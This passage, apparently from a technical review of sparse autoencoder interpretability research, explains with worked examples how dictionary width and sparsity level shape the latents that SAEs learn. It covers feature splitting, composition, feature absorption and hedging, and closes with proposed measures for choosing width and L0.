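The similarity threshold and the measured effect give the same result for 80 per cent of the latents. By similarity, 657 latents (43 per cent) are novel, but 909 (59 per cent) improve the smaller SAE. The share that counts as new therefore depends on the criterion, and Bussmann and Leask say they chose the GPT-2 threshold of 0.7 "somewhat arbitrarily". The lower threshold of 0.4 for Gemma also makes the two models harder to compare, because a latent whose closest counterpart has a similarity of 0.5 counts as novel in GPT-2 but familiar in Gemma.

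The existence of novel latents doesn't depend on the exact threshold, though. Adding all 657 novel latents to the smaller SAE at once cut its error by almost 10 per cent, roughly half of the gap between the two SAEs. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size, 94 per cent of latents had a counterpart with similarity above 0.7, so chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain most of the 43 per cent.

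Reconstruction latents behaved differently. Leask and colleagues swapped them in as groups, removing the similar latents from the smaller SAE at the same time. Nearly every swap reduced the number of active latents, but most also slightly increased the error. The larger dictionary seems to include these latents mainly because of the sparsity penalty, since they represent much the same information with fewer active latents.

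Bussmann and Leask also tried keeping only the novel latents from a series of SAEs. The resulting "Frankenstein" SAE, with 40,214 latents, had a lower error than the ordinary SAE with 98,304, but the comparison is unfair because this was partly due to using many more latents at once. A reader of their post suggested that mixing sizes might still make sense because, at any one size, some features have already split too finely while others are still too rare to have appeared. Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE, for example, had eleven latents for San Francisco and none for many London boroughs.

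### Why an SAE learns "blue square"

Some latents in the larger GPT-2 SAEs were similar to several latents in a smaller one. Splitting does not explain these, because a latent produced by a split should come from only one latent in the smaller SAE. They look more like combinations, such as "blue square" in the earlier example of colours and shapes.

Let b and s be the directions for "blue" and "square", each of length one, so that a blue square produces the activation b + s. A single latent in the direction of b + s reconstructs this activation exactly, with an L1 penalty equal to the activation's length. When b and s are perpendicular, this reduces the penalty from 2 to about 1.41, as already described.

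How much merging two features reduces the L1 norm depends on the angle between them. If their cosine similarity is c, the combined latent has an activation of √(2 + 2c), so the reduction is 2 − √(2 + 2c). This is 0.59 for perpendicular features, 0.27 when c is 0.5, and zero when the two directions coincide. An L1 penalty therefore favours merging unrelated features more strongly than merging similar ones. If the analyst instead penalises the number of active latents or fixes it at k, merging frees one latent at any angle.

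A small dictionary has too few latents to represent every combination separately. With seven latents, an SAE can keep one for each of the three colours and three shapes, and add one for the most common combination. With nine, it can give every coloured shape its own latent, and a separate latent for "blue" is then useful only if some inputs have a colour but no shape.

There are even more combinations to learn if the features vary in strength. If the blue is half as strong, the activation is 0.5b + s, and the "blue square" latent leaves 10 per cent of the activation's squared length unexplained. A still larger dictionary can remove this error by adding a latent for pale blue squares.

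The similarity threshold used in stitching can make a combination of existing features count as novel. "Blue square" has a similarity of 0.707 to each of its parts, so it barely counts as a reconstruction latent at a threshold of 0.7. An equal combination of three perpendicular features has a similarity of only 0.577 to each and would count as novel, although it contains nothing new. At a threshold of 0.4, equal combinations of up to six such features would count as reconstruction latents. Such mistakes were probably rare between the two smallest GPT-2 SAEs, where only 29 of the 657 novel latents raised the error, but larger dictionaries have more room for combinations.

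Growth can therefore have four outcomes in different parts of a dictionary.

| Outcome | Similar latents in the smaller SAE | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No change | One, nearly identical | "With", which has a latent in both of the two smallest GPT-2 SAEs (similarity 0.99) |
| Splitting | One, the parent of several new latents | Weekdays, which become Monday, Tuesday and so on |
| Composition | Several | "Blue square" |
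| Novelty | None | "Make sure" |

The weekday example also comes from the discussion of Bussmann and Leask's post. The smallest GPT-2 SAE had a single weekday latent, and the one with 49,152 latents had latents for individual days. The weekday latent's direction was close to the average of the individual-day latents' directions, as expected if one concept simply splits into narrower ones.

Novelty shows that the smaller dictionary was incomplete, and composition shows that the larger one is not atomic, so both count against the idea that some dictionary size gives canonical units. Splitting is harder to interpret, because it may reveal a distinction that the network makes or just divide the data more finely. Latents that stay the same as the dictionary grows are the best candidates for real features, and they are common. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg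 (2026) report that about 70 per cent of the latents in their SAEs of about 4,000 latents have matches in every larger SAE they trained.

### Taking latents apart

If large SAEs contain combinations, it should be possible to break their latents down further. Leask and colleagues did this with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on another SAE's decoder directions instead of a network's activations. They trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents to reconstruct each of the 49,152 decoder directions in one of their GPT-2 SAEs, using four meta-latents per direction on average.

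The latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Overall, the meta-SAE explained 55 per cent of the variance in the latents' directions. That is a lot for four entries per direction, since random directions in 768 dimensions would have much less in common, but it leaves almost half the variance unexplained.

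To check whether the decompositions made sense, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. It was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The test was fairly easy because the four wrong candidates were random latents. Someone who knows only "scientist" and "German" would choose Einstein over four unrelated topics.

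The meta-latents resembled the latents of a small ordinary SAE about the same size as the meta-SAE. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest latent direction from an SAE like this and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE did only slightly worse. So latents in a small SAE can serve as building blocks for those in a large one.

The meta-latents describe what one latent's direction has in common with others, which can be an association or a matter of spelling as well as a component of the concept. The latent for Android, the operating system, decomposed into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities, although Californian cities are not part of what Android is. The decomposition of the rugby latent included words that start with R. Decomposing the Einstein latent into scientist and German therefore doesn't show that the network builds Einstein out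 of those concepts. A network could treat Einstein as a single thing and still store it near other scientists.

Whether a latent is atomic by this test also depends on the meta-SAE's own dictionary size and sparsity level, which the analyst has to choose. With 49,152 meta-latents, for example, the meta-SAE could have given every latent's direction its own entry and decomposed none of them.

### Does splitting ever stop?

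Bricken and colleagues' conjecture about true features concerned an unlimited dictionary, and later theory suggests that the limit is less attractive than they hoped. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, studied the best possible solutions to the objective with an L1 penalty. In such a solution, no latent turns on only while another is active. Suppose that a network represents a bird as "animal" plus whatever distinguishes birds. The arithmetic is the same as for the blue square, so one latent for the whole bird is cheaper than "animal" and "bird" together. The best dictionary then has a latent for birds and another for the remaining animals, even though the network itself uses a general "animal" direction. (When "animal" survives but fails to fire for birds, researchers call it feature absorption, which also depends on the sparsity level.)

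The disappearance of a broad latent is therefore poor evidence that the network has no broad concept. Dorrell makes this argument about the base64 latents.

Dorrell finds that as the dictionary grows without limit, the objective assigns a latent to every separate direction in which the data contain a point. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar end point, where each item in the dataset has its own latent. This is analogous to k-means with as many clusters as points. On this account, an unlimited dictionary would return a list of the data rather than a set of true features.

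Nobody trains dictionaries close to that size, so the limit may have little bearing on actual SAEs. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested progressively larger dictionaries on networks with 64 hidden neurons that performed three small logical tasks, so the number of meaningful features had a known bound. The dictionaries had from half to sixteen times as many latents as the network had neurons. With an L1 penalty of 0.1 or more, the method's feature count levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a penalty of 0.01 it kept rising, and with a penalty of 10 the features vanished.

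The plateau is encouraging because it shows that a larger dictionary does not always produce more units. But an analyst has to know which penalties are suitable, and the known tasks here provided a check that is not available for real language models. Peng and colleagues also report that broad latents lost to splitting can return at larger widths if the sparsity level suits them.

### Description length as a rule for choosing width

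If neither reconstruction error nor sparsity selects a sensible width, perhaps a measure that combines them will. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the SAE that gives the shortest description of the activations for a given level of error. They call the result an MDL-SAE, after the minimum description length principle. A simple upper bound on the number of bits needed for one token is

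L0 × (B + log₂ D),

where D is the dictionary size and B is the number of bits needed to state how strongly a latent is active. The term log₂ D is the cost of saying which latent it is. A wider dictionary usually needs fewer active latents, but each one costs more to name.

For a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, and 7 bits per strength, the bound on description length is 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 activations directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. The paper gives 13,993 bits for this case, but its formula gives about 2,006. Identifying the entry takes 1,999 bits, and the published figure comes from multiplying this by 7 instead of adding 7. The SAE still has the shortest description, although it is the only one of the three that loses information.

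They tested the rule on handwritten digits by training SAEs of different widths to the same reconstruction error. Narrow SAEs with many active latents learned small fragments of digits, and very wide ones with few active latents learned something close to whole digits. An SAE between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its latents resembled pen strokes that several digits could share.

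The rule also separates useful splitting from wasteful splitting. Suppose features A and B each appear in 10 per cent of inputs. An SAE can represent them with two latents, one for each, or with three, for "A only", "B only" and "both". Three latents always give the lower L0. If A and B are independent, however, the two latents need 0.94 bits per input and the three need 0.95, so keeping A and B whole gives the shorter description. If they occur together in 8 per cent of inputs, the three latents need only 0.69 bits, so splitting gives the shorter description.

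In the example of colours and shapes, however, minimising description length favours "blue square" over "blue", just as sparsity does. If every input has one of three colours and one of three shapes, all equally common and independent, the six basic latents need 5.5 bits per input and the nine combinations need 4.5. The rule works against combinations when features are rare and independent, which may be the usual case in language, but it does not guarantee atomic units.

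The analyst also has to decide how much error to tolerate before the rule can pick a width. By the formula, with 7 bits per strength, Leask and colleagues' smallest GPT-2 SAE needs 584 bits per token and their largest needs 1,035. Description length alone would favor the smallest, but its error is more than twice as large. A stricter tolerance will generally lead to a finer dictionary.

Bricken and colleagues had tried a similar measure, the total information of the SAE and the data. They abandoned it because it did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed, and SAEs with hundreds of active latents could score better than sparser ones. They also disagree with Ayonrinde and colleagues about whether splitting a latent into more specific ones is wasteful. Bricken and colleagues' smallest SAE had a latent for the letter P at the start of a word, which larger SAEs replaced with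 many latents for P in different contexts. They considered this progress because they saw no reason for the network to use this layer to respond to P regardless of context. Ayonrinde and colleagues cite the same latents as an example of undesirable splitting, which uses up the dictionary without explaining more.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also suggest designing the autoencoder with a tree of latents. If "bird" can be active only when "animal" is, the description can omit "bird" whenever "animal" is inactive. The tree therefore always gives a shorter description than separate latents for birds and other animals, although it is never sparser. The saving can be tiny, though. If animals appear in 10 per cent of inputs and half of them are birds, the tree needs 0.569 bits per input and the separate latents need 0.573.

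### Penalising latents that decompose

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, tries to prevent composition during training instead of choosing among finished SAEs. The method trains a meta-SAE alongside the main one and penalises the main SAE for directions that the meta-SAE can easily rebuild. If dᵢ is the direction of latent i and d̂ᵢ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of it, the penalty for that latent is

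pᵢ = exp(−‖dᵢ − d̂ᵢ‖²/σ²).

The analyst sets σ² and a weight for the average penalty. With σ² = 1 and directions of length one, the penalty is 1 for a direction that the meta-SAE rebuilds perfectly and 0.37 for one it cannot rebuild at all. Training alternates between the two SAEs, so the main SAE keeps shifting its directions away from those the meta-SAE has learned to rebuild.

Levinson tested this on GPT-2 Large with 20,480 latents and 1,800 meta-latents. In the best configuration, the average correlation between the firing of two latents fell by 7.5 per cent. A language model also judged how well descriptions of the latents distinguished real examples from altered ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, although only 51.6 per cent of latents scored higher than their counterparts in an ordinary SAE. Reconstruction error rose by 9.3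 per cent. On the larger model Gemma 2 9B, description scores also rose, but the correlation results were inconclusive and the SAEs had not finished training.

The examples are mostly words with several senses. An ordinary SAE had one latent for "too", while the new method produced separate latents for "too hot" and "me too". On Gemma, it separated baked cookies from browser cookies. These distinctions are sensible, but they look like ordinary feature splitting within a dictionary of fixed size, and none shows a combination such as "blue square" being separated back into its parts. The new latents were also not always easier to describe. The single latent for "too" scored 0.727, while its replacements scored 0.681 and 0.174.

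At the highest penalty weight, correlations between latents rose above those of the ordinary SAE. Levinson attributes this to the penalty forcing directions apart even where their similarity reflects real structure in the data. If so, the analyst must judge how much similarity is real. Levinson tested only one size of meta-dictionary, so "atomic" here means hard to rebuild from a few of 1,800 meta-latents.

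### Choosing a width for the task

Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths and keeping the one that works best for the task. They tested their GPT-2 SAEs on eight classification problems, such as telling whether an Amazon review is positive, using the single most useful latent for each. The relationship between dictionary size and accuracy varied by problem. They also tried to remove one concept without disturbing others by switching off up to 50 latents. Larger SAEs generally did worse at this, though not with every increase in size, possibly because a concept that has split many times is spread across more than 50 latents.

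This approach can determine how wide the dictionary should be, much as the range of Ben-David's fungus determined the number of plant groups. But the answer depends on the task, and different sets of concepts from the same network can suit different tasks.

Width can also distort comparisons between models. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) found that a smaller share of latents had an identifiable computational role in an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B than in one for Gemma-2-9B. The paper offers two possible explanations. First, the Llama SAE had 32,768 latents and the Gemma SAE had 16,384, so the same number of latents with a role would make up a smaller share of the Llama SAE. If each had 5,000, the shares would be 15 and 31 per cent. Second, splitting could lower the Llama figure further by dividing one latent's role among several, each of which may then fall below the cut-off.

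In *Med-SegLens*, Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli (2026) chose a dictionary width by training SAEs of three sizes on networks that outline tumours in brain scans. The expansion factors, or numbers of latents per activation dimension, were 8, 16 and 32. They compared reconstruction quality and the share of dead latents on scans of adults with tumours. The smallest dictionary gave broad latents that were harder to interpret. The largest gave narrower ones through splitting, but many of its latents were dead. They chose 16 as the best compromise and used it in all their experiments.

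This is a reasonable way to get a working tool, but the share of dead latents depends partly on the training procedure. Templeton and colleagues found that 65 per cent of the latents in their largest SAE were dead, and they expected better training to reduce that share. The criterion may still reflect more than training, because Ayonrinde and colleagues noticed that dead latents began to increase at about the same width as description length did, although they did not test this systematically.

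The study's main results also use the chosen factor of 16. Ahmed and colleagues matched latents between networks trained on different groups of patients and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a similarity of at least 0.8. By this measure, the networks for adults and children with tumours shared 58.9 per cent of their latents, and those for adults with tumours and healthy adults shared 36.1 per cent. These percentages could be quite different with a factor of 8 or 32, because a broad latent for tumour edges might match across two groups even if some of the narrower latents that replace it in a larger dictionary did not.

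## What happens when the sparsity level is set differently?

An SAE can have room for a general latent and a more specific one and still not use them together. Suppose again that a network represents every animal with one direction, a₁, and adds a second, a₂, for birds. The activation is z₁a₁ + z₂a₂, where z₁ and z₂ are the strengths of the two features and z₂ is zero for other animals. For any number λ (which here is not the penalty weight of earlier sections),

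z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + λz₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ − λa₁).

The right-hand side describes the same activation with a different pair of latents, one for a₁ and one for a₂ − λa₁. If both features have strength 1 and λ is −1, the weight on a₁ for a bird is 1 − 1 = 0. The animal latent then does not fire, and a single latent in the direction a₁ + a₂ reconstructs the whole activation. For other animals, z₂ is zero, so the animal latent fires as before.

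This is feature absorption, which cuts the number of active latents for a bird from two to one without adding error. It works because every bird is an animal. If the bird feature a₂ sometimes occurred without the animal feature a₁, the animal latent would need an activation of −1 to cancel the unwanted a₁, but SAE latents cannot be negative.

The two sides of the equation are equal for every input, so reconstruction error is the same for both descriptions, and the preference for absorption comes entirely from sparsity. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, proved this for an L1 penalty by moving λ gradually from 0 to −1. If 20 per cent of inputs contain a non-bird animal and 5 per cent a bird, the average total weight falls steadily from 0.30 to 0.25. The proof lets the bird latent's direction grow longer than one. If directions have a fixed length, the total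 falls only to 0.27, but every step still reduces it. A penalty on the number of active latents falls only when a latent's weight reaches zero.

Real features vary in strength, so absorption can be partial. In a toy model where the general feature's strength varied, Chanin and colleagues found that its latent sometimes fired weakly alongside the specific one. It fired at 0.22 when the general feature had strength 1, at 0.12 when the strength was 0.9, and not at all at 0.75. Absorption can also occur when the specific feature doesn't always imply the general one. In a case where the specific feature occurred without the general one 5 per cent of the time, the general latent fired at only 0.67 when both features were present.

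A strong sparsity penalty can also remove specific latents and keep the general one. *HiPACE* (2026) calls this absorption too, although it is nearly the reverse. Suppose k kinds of fruit are present at once, each adding detail of size α to a shared "fruit" direction. Using only the fruit latent leaves a squared error of kα², while using a separate latent for each kind leaves no error but activates k latents instead of one. Using only the fruit latent gives a lower total loss once the penalty per active latent exceeds α²k/(k − 1). With α = 0.5, this threshold is 0.5 for two kinds of fruit and 0.375 for three.

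### The latent that missed "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in language models using a concept with an undisputed correct answer, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that asked for a word's first letter and recorded the model's activations at that word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied directly to the activations. They then found the SAE latent most similar to each probe and compared how well the two identified words starting with that letter.

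No SAE in the Gemma Scope collection matched the probes, and the kind of error depended on L0. At low L0, the latents were usually right when they fired but missed many words. At high L0, they caught more words but also fired on wrong ones. The best balance varied by letter, but was generally at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the network and 50 to 100 in the second half.

One SAE, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, had a latent that looked like a good detector of words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of cases found, was 0.81 out of 1. But it did not fire on "short"; a latent specific to that word fired instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

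Switching off the "short" latent reduced the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other latent. After the researchers removed the S direction from the "short" latent, switching that latent off no longer had a significant effect. This is good evidence that the network represents "short" as a word starting with S, and that the exception comes from the SAE. Comparing reconstructions could not have shown this, because the absorbed and unabsorbed descriptions reconstruct the same activations.

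Chanin and colleagues used this test to calculate an absorption rate. They counted a word as a case of absorption if the probe classified it correctly, every main latent for the letter missed it, and one other latent, pointing slightly in the probe's direction, had by far the largest effect on the answer. The rate was the number of these words divided by the number the probe classified correctly. The rate was higher in SAEs with more latents and in those with lower L0. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds for Gemma and some they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

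The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it doesn't count cases where several latents share the absorption or the main latent fires weakly. It also fails after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, where the network has already copied the first letter to a later position in the prompt. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes a later version in the SAEBench test suite, which works more consistently across layers because it measures each latent's contribution to the probe directly.

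"Starts with S" is still the researchers' concept, and the latent may never have represented exactly that. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) revisited the first-letter task with 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. For each letter, they took the most selective latent that fired on at least 70 per cent of the tokens starting with that letter. Only 5 per cent of these latents closely matched the first-letter concept. The one for B, for example, also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", and such latents also favoured tokens with the letter in second place. The SAEs seemed to have learned something more like "this letter near the start".

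In one of these SAEs, the S latent missed 682 tokens that start with S. A latent for the fragment "st" fired on 306 of them, but it also fired on "estanding". In general, about half of the tokens that absorbing latents fired on did not start with the letter. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest that absorption can be an overlap between two of the model's concepts rather than a gap in a hierarchy. This weakens the claim that every missed word is an error, but it does not account for "short", where the ablation showed that the S direction had an effect.

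They also followed pairs of general and specific latents as L0 rose. The chance that the general latent fired when the specific one did was 0.41 at low L0, 0.91 at medium L0 and 0.99 at high L0. At high L0, however, latents became so broad that they fired for unrelated things. In TopK SAEs, when the general latent failed to fire alongside the specific one, it usually had a positive score and was left out only because k other latents scored higher.

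### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Absorption gets worse as a dictionary grows, but a smaller dictionary leads to a different problem. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging* that when an SAE has too few latents for all the features, it tends to mix correlated features into the latents it has.

The simplest case is an SAE with one latent and two features in perpendicular directions. Suppose the first feature occurs alone in 30 per cent of inputs and with the second in 10 per cent, and the second never occurs alone. A latent that points along the first feature leaves an average squared error of 0.10, because it misses the second feature. Tilting the latent about 17 degrees towards the second feature reduces the error to 0.07. The tilt slightly worsens the reconstruction of inputs with only the first feature, but improves the reconstruction of inputs with both by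 more.

When an SAE has only one latent for two correlated features, the latent can mix the second feature into the first. A sparsity penalty does little to prevent this if the second feature occurs only with the first, because the latent already fires on those inputs. The penalty can help if the second feature also occurs alone, because mixing then makes the latent fire on extra inputs, which raises the penalty. With positively correlated features of this kind, Chanin and colleagues found mixing at an L1 weight of 0.001 but not at 0.1. When the features were negatively correlated, the latent included a negative amount of the second feature, and increasing the L1 weight did not help. An SAE with two latents recovered both correlated features.

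To measure hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it. They also continued training a copy without the added latents on the same text. If the old latents had contained parts of features that now had their own latents, the old latents' directions should shift along those of the new latents. The shift was much larger in narrow SAEs, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it remained above chance even at 65,536, the largest size tested. In one case, a new latent responded to style sheets in web pages, and the old latent that lost most of this direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for linking style sheets.

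| | Absorption | Hedging in a narrow dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the pressure | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Features affected | A general feature and a specific one that implies it | Any correlated features |
| Effect on the latents | Both features have latents, but the general one misses some inputs | One feature has no latent, and part of it enters another's |
| With a wider dictionary | Worse | Better |
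| With a lower L0 | Worse | Somewhat worse in BatchTopK SAEs |

No width is clearly safe from both problems. Large language models probably have more features than any SAE has latents, and most features are probably correlated with some others, so Chanin and colleagues expect hedging to be the norm.

### Training small and large dictionaries together

Matryoshka SAEs are meant to keep general latents in a large dictionary. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained one SAE with 65,536 latents to reconstruct each activation five times. The first reconstruction could use only the first 2,048 latents, the second only the first 6,144, and so on up to the full dictionary. The training loss is the sum of the five reconstruction errors.

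This penalizes absorption. Suppose the animal latent is in the smallest dictionary and the bird latent is not. If the animal latent fires for a bird, the smallest dictionary misses only a₂, for a squared error of 1. If it does not fire, the smallest dictionary misses both a₁ and a₂, for a squared error of 2. The full dictionary could still use one fewer active latent through absorption, but this would make the smallest dictionary's reconstruction worse.

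In Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed an average of one latent per first letter, compared with three for the BatchTopK SAE. Matryoshka SAEs also did better when the researchers tried to remove one concept without disturbing others. As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady on almost all the tests, while other designs often got worse.

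For a smaller model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had a latent for female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on Lily or Sue, which had their own latents. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for the names but also had a general latent that fired on them.

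The Matryoshka SAE's direct drawbacks were modest. It explained 70 per cent of the variance in Gemma's activations instead of 72 per cent, and its five reconstructions increased training time by about half. A less obvious drawback is hedging, in which narrow SAEs mix correlated features. Chanin and colleagues point out that the inner dictionaries do this too, because they are in effect narrow SAEs.

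They proposed giving the inner reconstructions less weight. Hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder and absorption subtracts some, so the two can cancel. In a toy model with one general feature and three specific ones, an inner weight of 0.25 gave almost perfect latents, while a weight of zero gave absorption and a very large weight gave hedging. On Gemma 2 2B, they used five levels and gave each level about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. This beat the standard Matryoshka SAE and the ordinary SAE on several tests, although heavier inner weights did better on one concept-removal test, and they could not explain why. They also showed that one weight cannot always balance every pair of features.

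Matryoshka SAEs are a clear improvement for someone who needs a reliable latent for "female words", but they are weaker evidence about the network's own concepts, because a small inner dictionary has to learn general latents whether or not the network uses them. The analyst also has to choose several dictionary sizes and their weights instead of one size. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nested training does not guarantee that the same useful latents will appear at different sparsity levels.

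### When better reconstruction means worse concepts

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found that hedging, the mixing of features, also occurs when an SAE has enough latents but too few can be active at once. They built artificial activations from known features, so they knew both the correct dictionary and the average number of features present, which they call the true L0.

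Their smallest model had five features, each present in 40 per cent of inputs, for a true L0 of 2. The first feature was positively correlated with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK SAE with L0 set to 2 recovered all five features. With L0 set to 1.8, the latents for the other four features each also contained some of the first. The researchers had initialized this SAE at the correct solution, so training moved it away from that solution. When they made the correlations negative, the four latents contained a negative amount of the first feature. There was no mixing when they removed the correlations.

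Negative correlations matter because most topics in language rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter". Increasing this latent to steer a model would also unintentionally push the model away from Harry Potter. They suspect that this kind of mixing helps explain why steering with SAEs has often been disappointing.

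A larger model had 50 randomly correlated features and a true L0 of 11. An SAE with L0 set to 11 recovered all 50 features. With L0 set to 18, some latents mixed features, but many were still correct. With L0 set to 5, every latent was affected, and the latents for common features were affected most severely.

The SAE with an L0 of 5 nevertheless reconstructed the activations better than the correct dictionary limited to the same L0, with a mean squared error of 2.73 compared with 4.88. An average of eleven features are present, so the correct dictionary has to leave out about six. A dictionary that mixes features can use correlations to recover part of what is missing. If one feature often accompanies another, a latent that contains some of both will usually reduce the error, even though it no longer represents either feature alone.

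Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that this pressure exists whenever some input has more features than the SAE can use. Suppose two perpendicular features are each present with strength 1, but only the first one's latent can fire. The squared error is then 1. Adding 0.1 of the second feature to that latent tilts it and reduces the error to 0.80. The tilt adds at most 0.02 to the error on inputs where the second feature is absent or has its own active latent. For a small enough tilt, the decrease in error always exceeds the increase, because the decrease is proportional to the tilt and the increase to its square. The correct dictionary is therefore not a local minimum of the error.

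The proof covers TopK SAEs without biases and does not explain all the experimental results. Because feature strengths are positive, its formula always favours adding a positive amount of the missing feature. The trained SAEs instead added negative amounts for negatively correlated features and nothing for uncorrelated ones. This is probably because they had a bias that could supply each feature's average, leaving only departures from that average to predict.

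Another of their examples shows how close hedging and absorption can be. The SAE can use only one latent at a time. One feature occurs alone in 40 per cent of inputs, and both features occur together in another 40 per cent. Separate latents for the two features give an average error of 0.4. Hedging, by mixing the features in a ratio of 3 to 2 in the first latent, reduces the error to about 0.15. Because the second feature never occurs alone, absorption leaves no error, using one latent for the first feature and one for the sum of both.

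These results undermine a common way of comparing SAEs. Researchers usually plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the design with the lowest error at each L0. In the 50-feature model, researchers following this rule would reject the correct dictionary at every L0 below 11. Even SAEs whose latents barely resembled the features had lower errors than the correct dictionary.

Starting training with L0 too low did more lasting damage than starting with it too high. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso began with an L0 of 20 and gradually lowered it to 11, the SAE recovered the features. When they began at 2 and raised it to 11, many latents remained wrong.

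### Looking for a suitable L0

In a real network, nobody has the correct dictionary for comparison. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore looked for a sign of mixing in the SAE itself. If many latents contain some of the same feature, their directions should become more alike. For an SAE with h latents and directions d₁, d₂ and so on, they define the decoder pairwise cosine similarity as

c_dec = 2/(h(h − 1)) × Σ |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)|,

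where the sum runs over every pair of latents once. This is the average similarity of two latents, ignoring its sign. If two otherwise perpendicular latents each have a component of 0.3 along the same third feature, their similarity is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 instead of zero.

In the 50-feature model, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still roughly lowest there when the researchers represented the 50 features in 40 dimensions, so their directions had to overlap.

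They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at a range of L0 values. In both models, c_dec rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. They also tested how well small sets of latents could solve more than 100 classification tasks, and performance peaked near the same L0. This agreement is encouraging because c_dec, unlike the classification tasks, uses no human labels. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100. If 200 is about right for these models, many of the latents researchers have studied are probably mixtures.

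The sparsity level may also affect the evidence about dictionary size. Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs all had L0 values below 45. Some of what looked like composition might have been mixing caused by a low L0, although a suitable L0 for GPT-2 could be quite different from Gemma's.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that the measure has limits. In layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, c_dec was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values above the elbow, and its minimum was within that range, so it is better at ruling out values that are too low than at choosing an exact one. In layer 12, c_dec was lowest at an L0 of around 200 for BatchTopK SAEs but closer to 250 to 300 for JumpReLU SAEs. The researchers also tried using c_dec to adjust L0 automatically during training, which worked in toy models but needed a lot of tuning in language models.

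A single L0 may also be too high for some latents and too low for others. At an L0 of 750 in layer 12, most latents' directions overlapped even less with arbitrary activations than at 200, which suggests less mixing. But there was a separate group of unusually strong overlaps, which suggests that other latents had become more mixed. JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each latent, did much better than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0.

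Treating a low c_dec as good also assumes that the correct directions are nearly perpendicular. The proof that mixing raises c_dec assumes exactly perpendicular features. But a network might well represent Monday and Tuesday in similar directions because it uses them similarly. An accurate dictionary would then contain similar latents and score worse on a measure that rewards dissimilar ones.

Ayonrinde and colleagues' description-length rule does not settle how to choose L0 at a fixed width. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note, the rule requires SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction error, but changing L0 at a fixed width changes that error.

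### How many latents make up a concept

The best L0 also depends on whether a concept must correspond to one latent or can correspond to several. Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on representations of ten kinds of image and on representations of restaurant and business reviews rated one to five stars. For each kind of image and each star rating, they ranked the latents by how well each identified it alone. They then required the top two to fire together, then the top three, and so on, and recorded how many latents worked best.

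This number rose with L0, with average rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.82. In a sparse SAE, each latent may cover only part of a concept, so requiring several to fire excludes too many examples of the concept. Latents in a denser SAE are broader, and requiring several to fire can exclude examples that don't belong. For photographs of tench, a kind of fish, one latent in a ReLU SAE had an F1 score of 0.446, while five together reached 0.768.

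Needing more latents isn't necessarily a disadvantage. In an experiment with artificial overlapping groups, Zhang and colleagues described each group by all the latents that fired on every member. With an L0 near 2, 59 per cent of groups in ReLU SAEs and 76 per cent in TopK SAEs shared their description with another group. With an L0 near 64, about three-quarters had descriptions that covered no other whole group. Combinations of latents were more precise at the higher L0, even though the individual latents were broader. Even so, a single TopK latent gave the best score across both designs for 12 of the 15 kinds of image and review.

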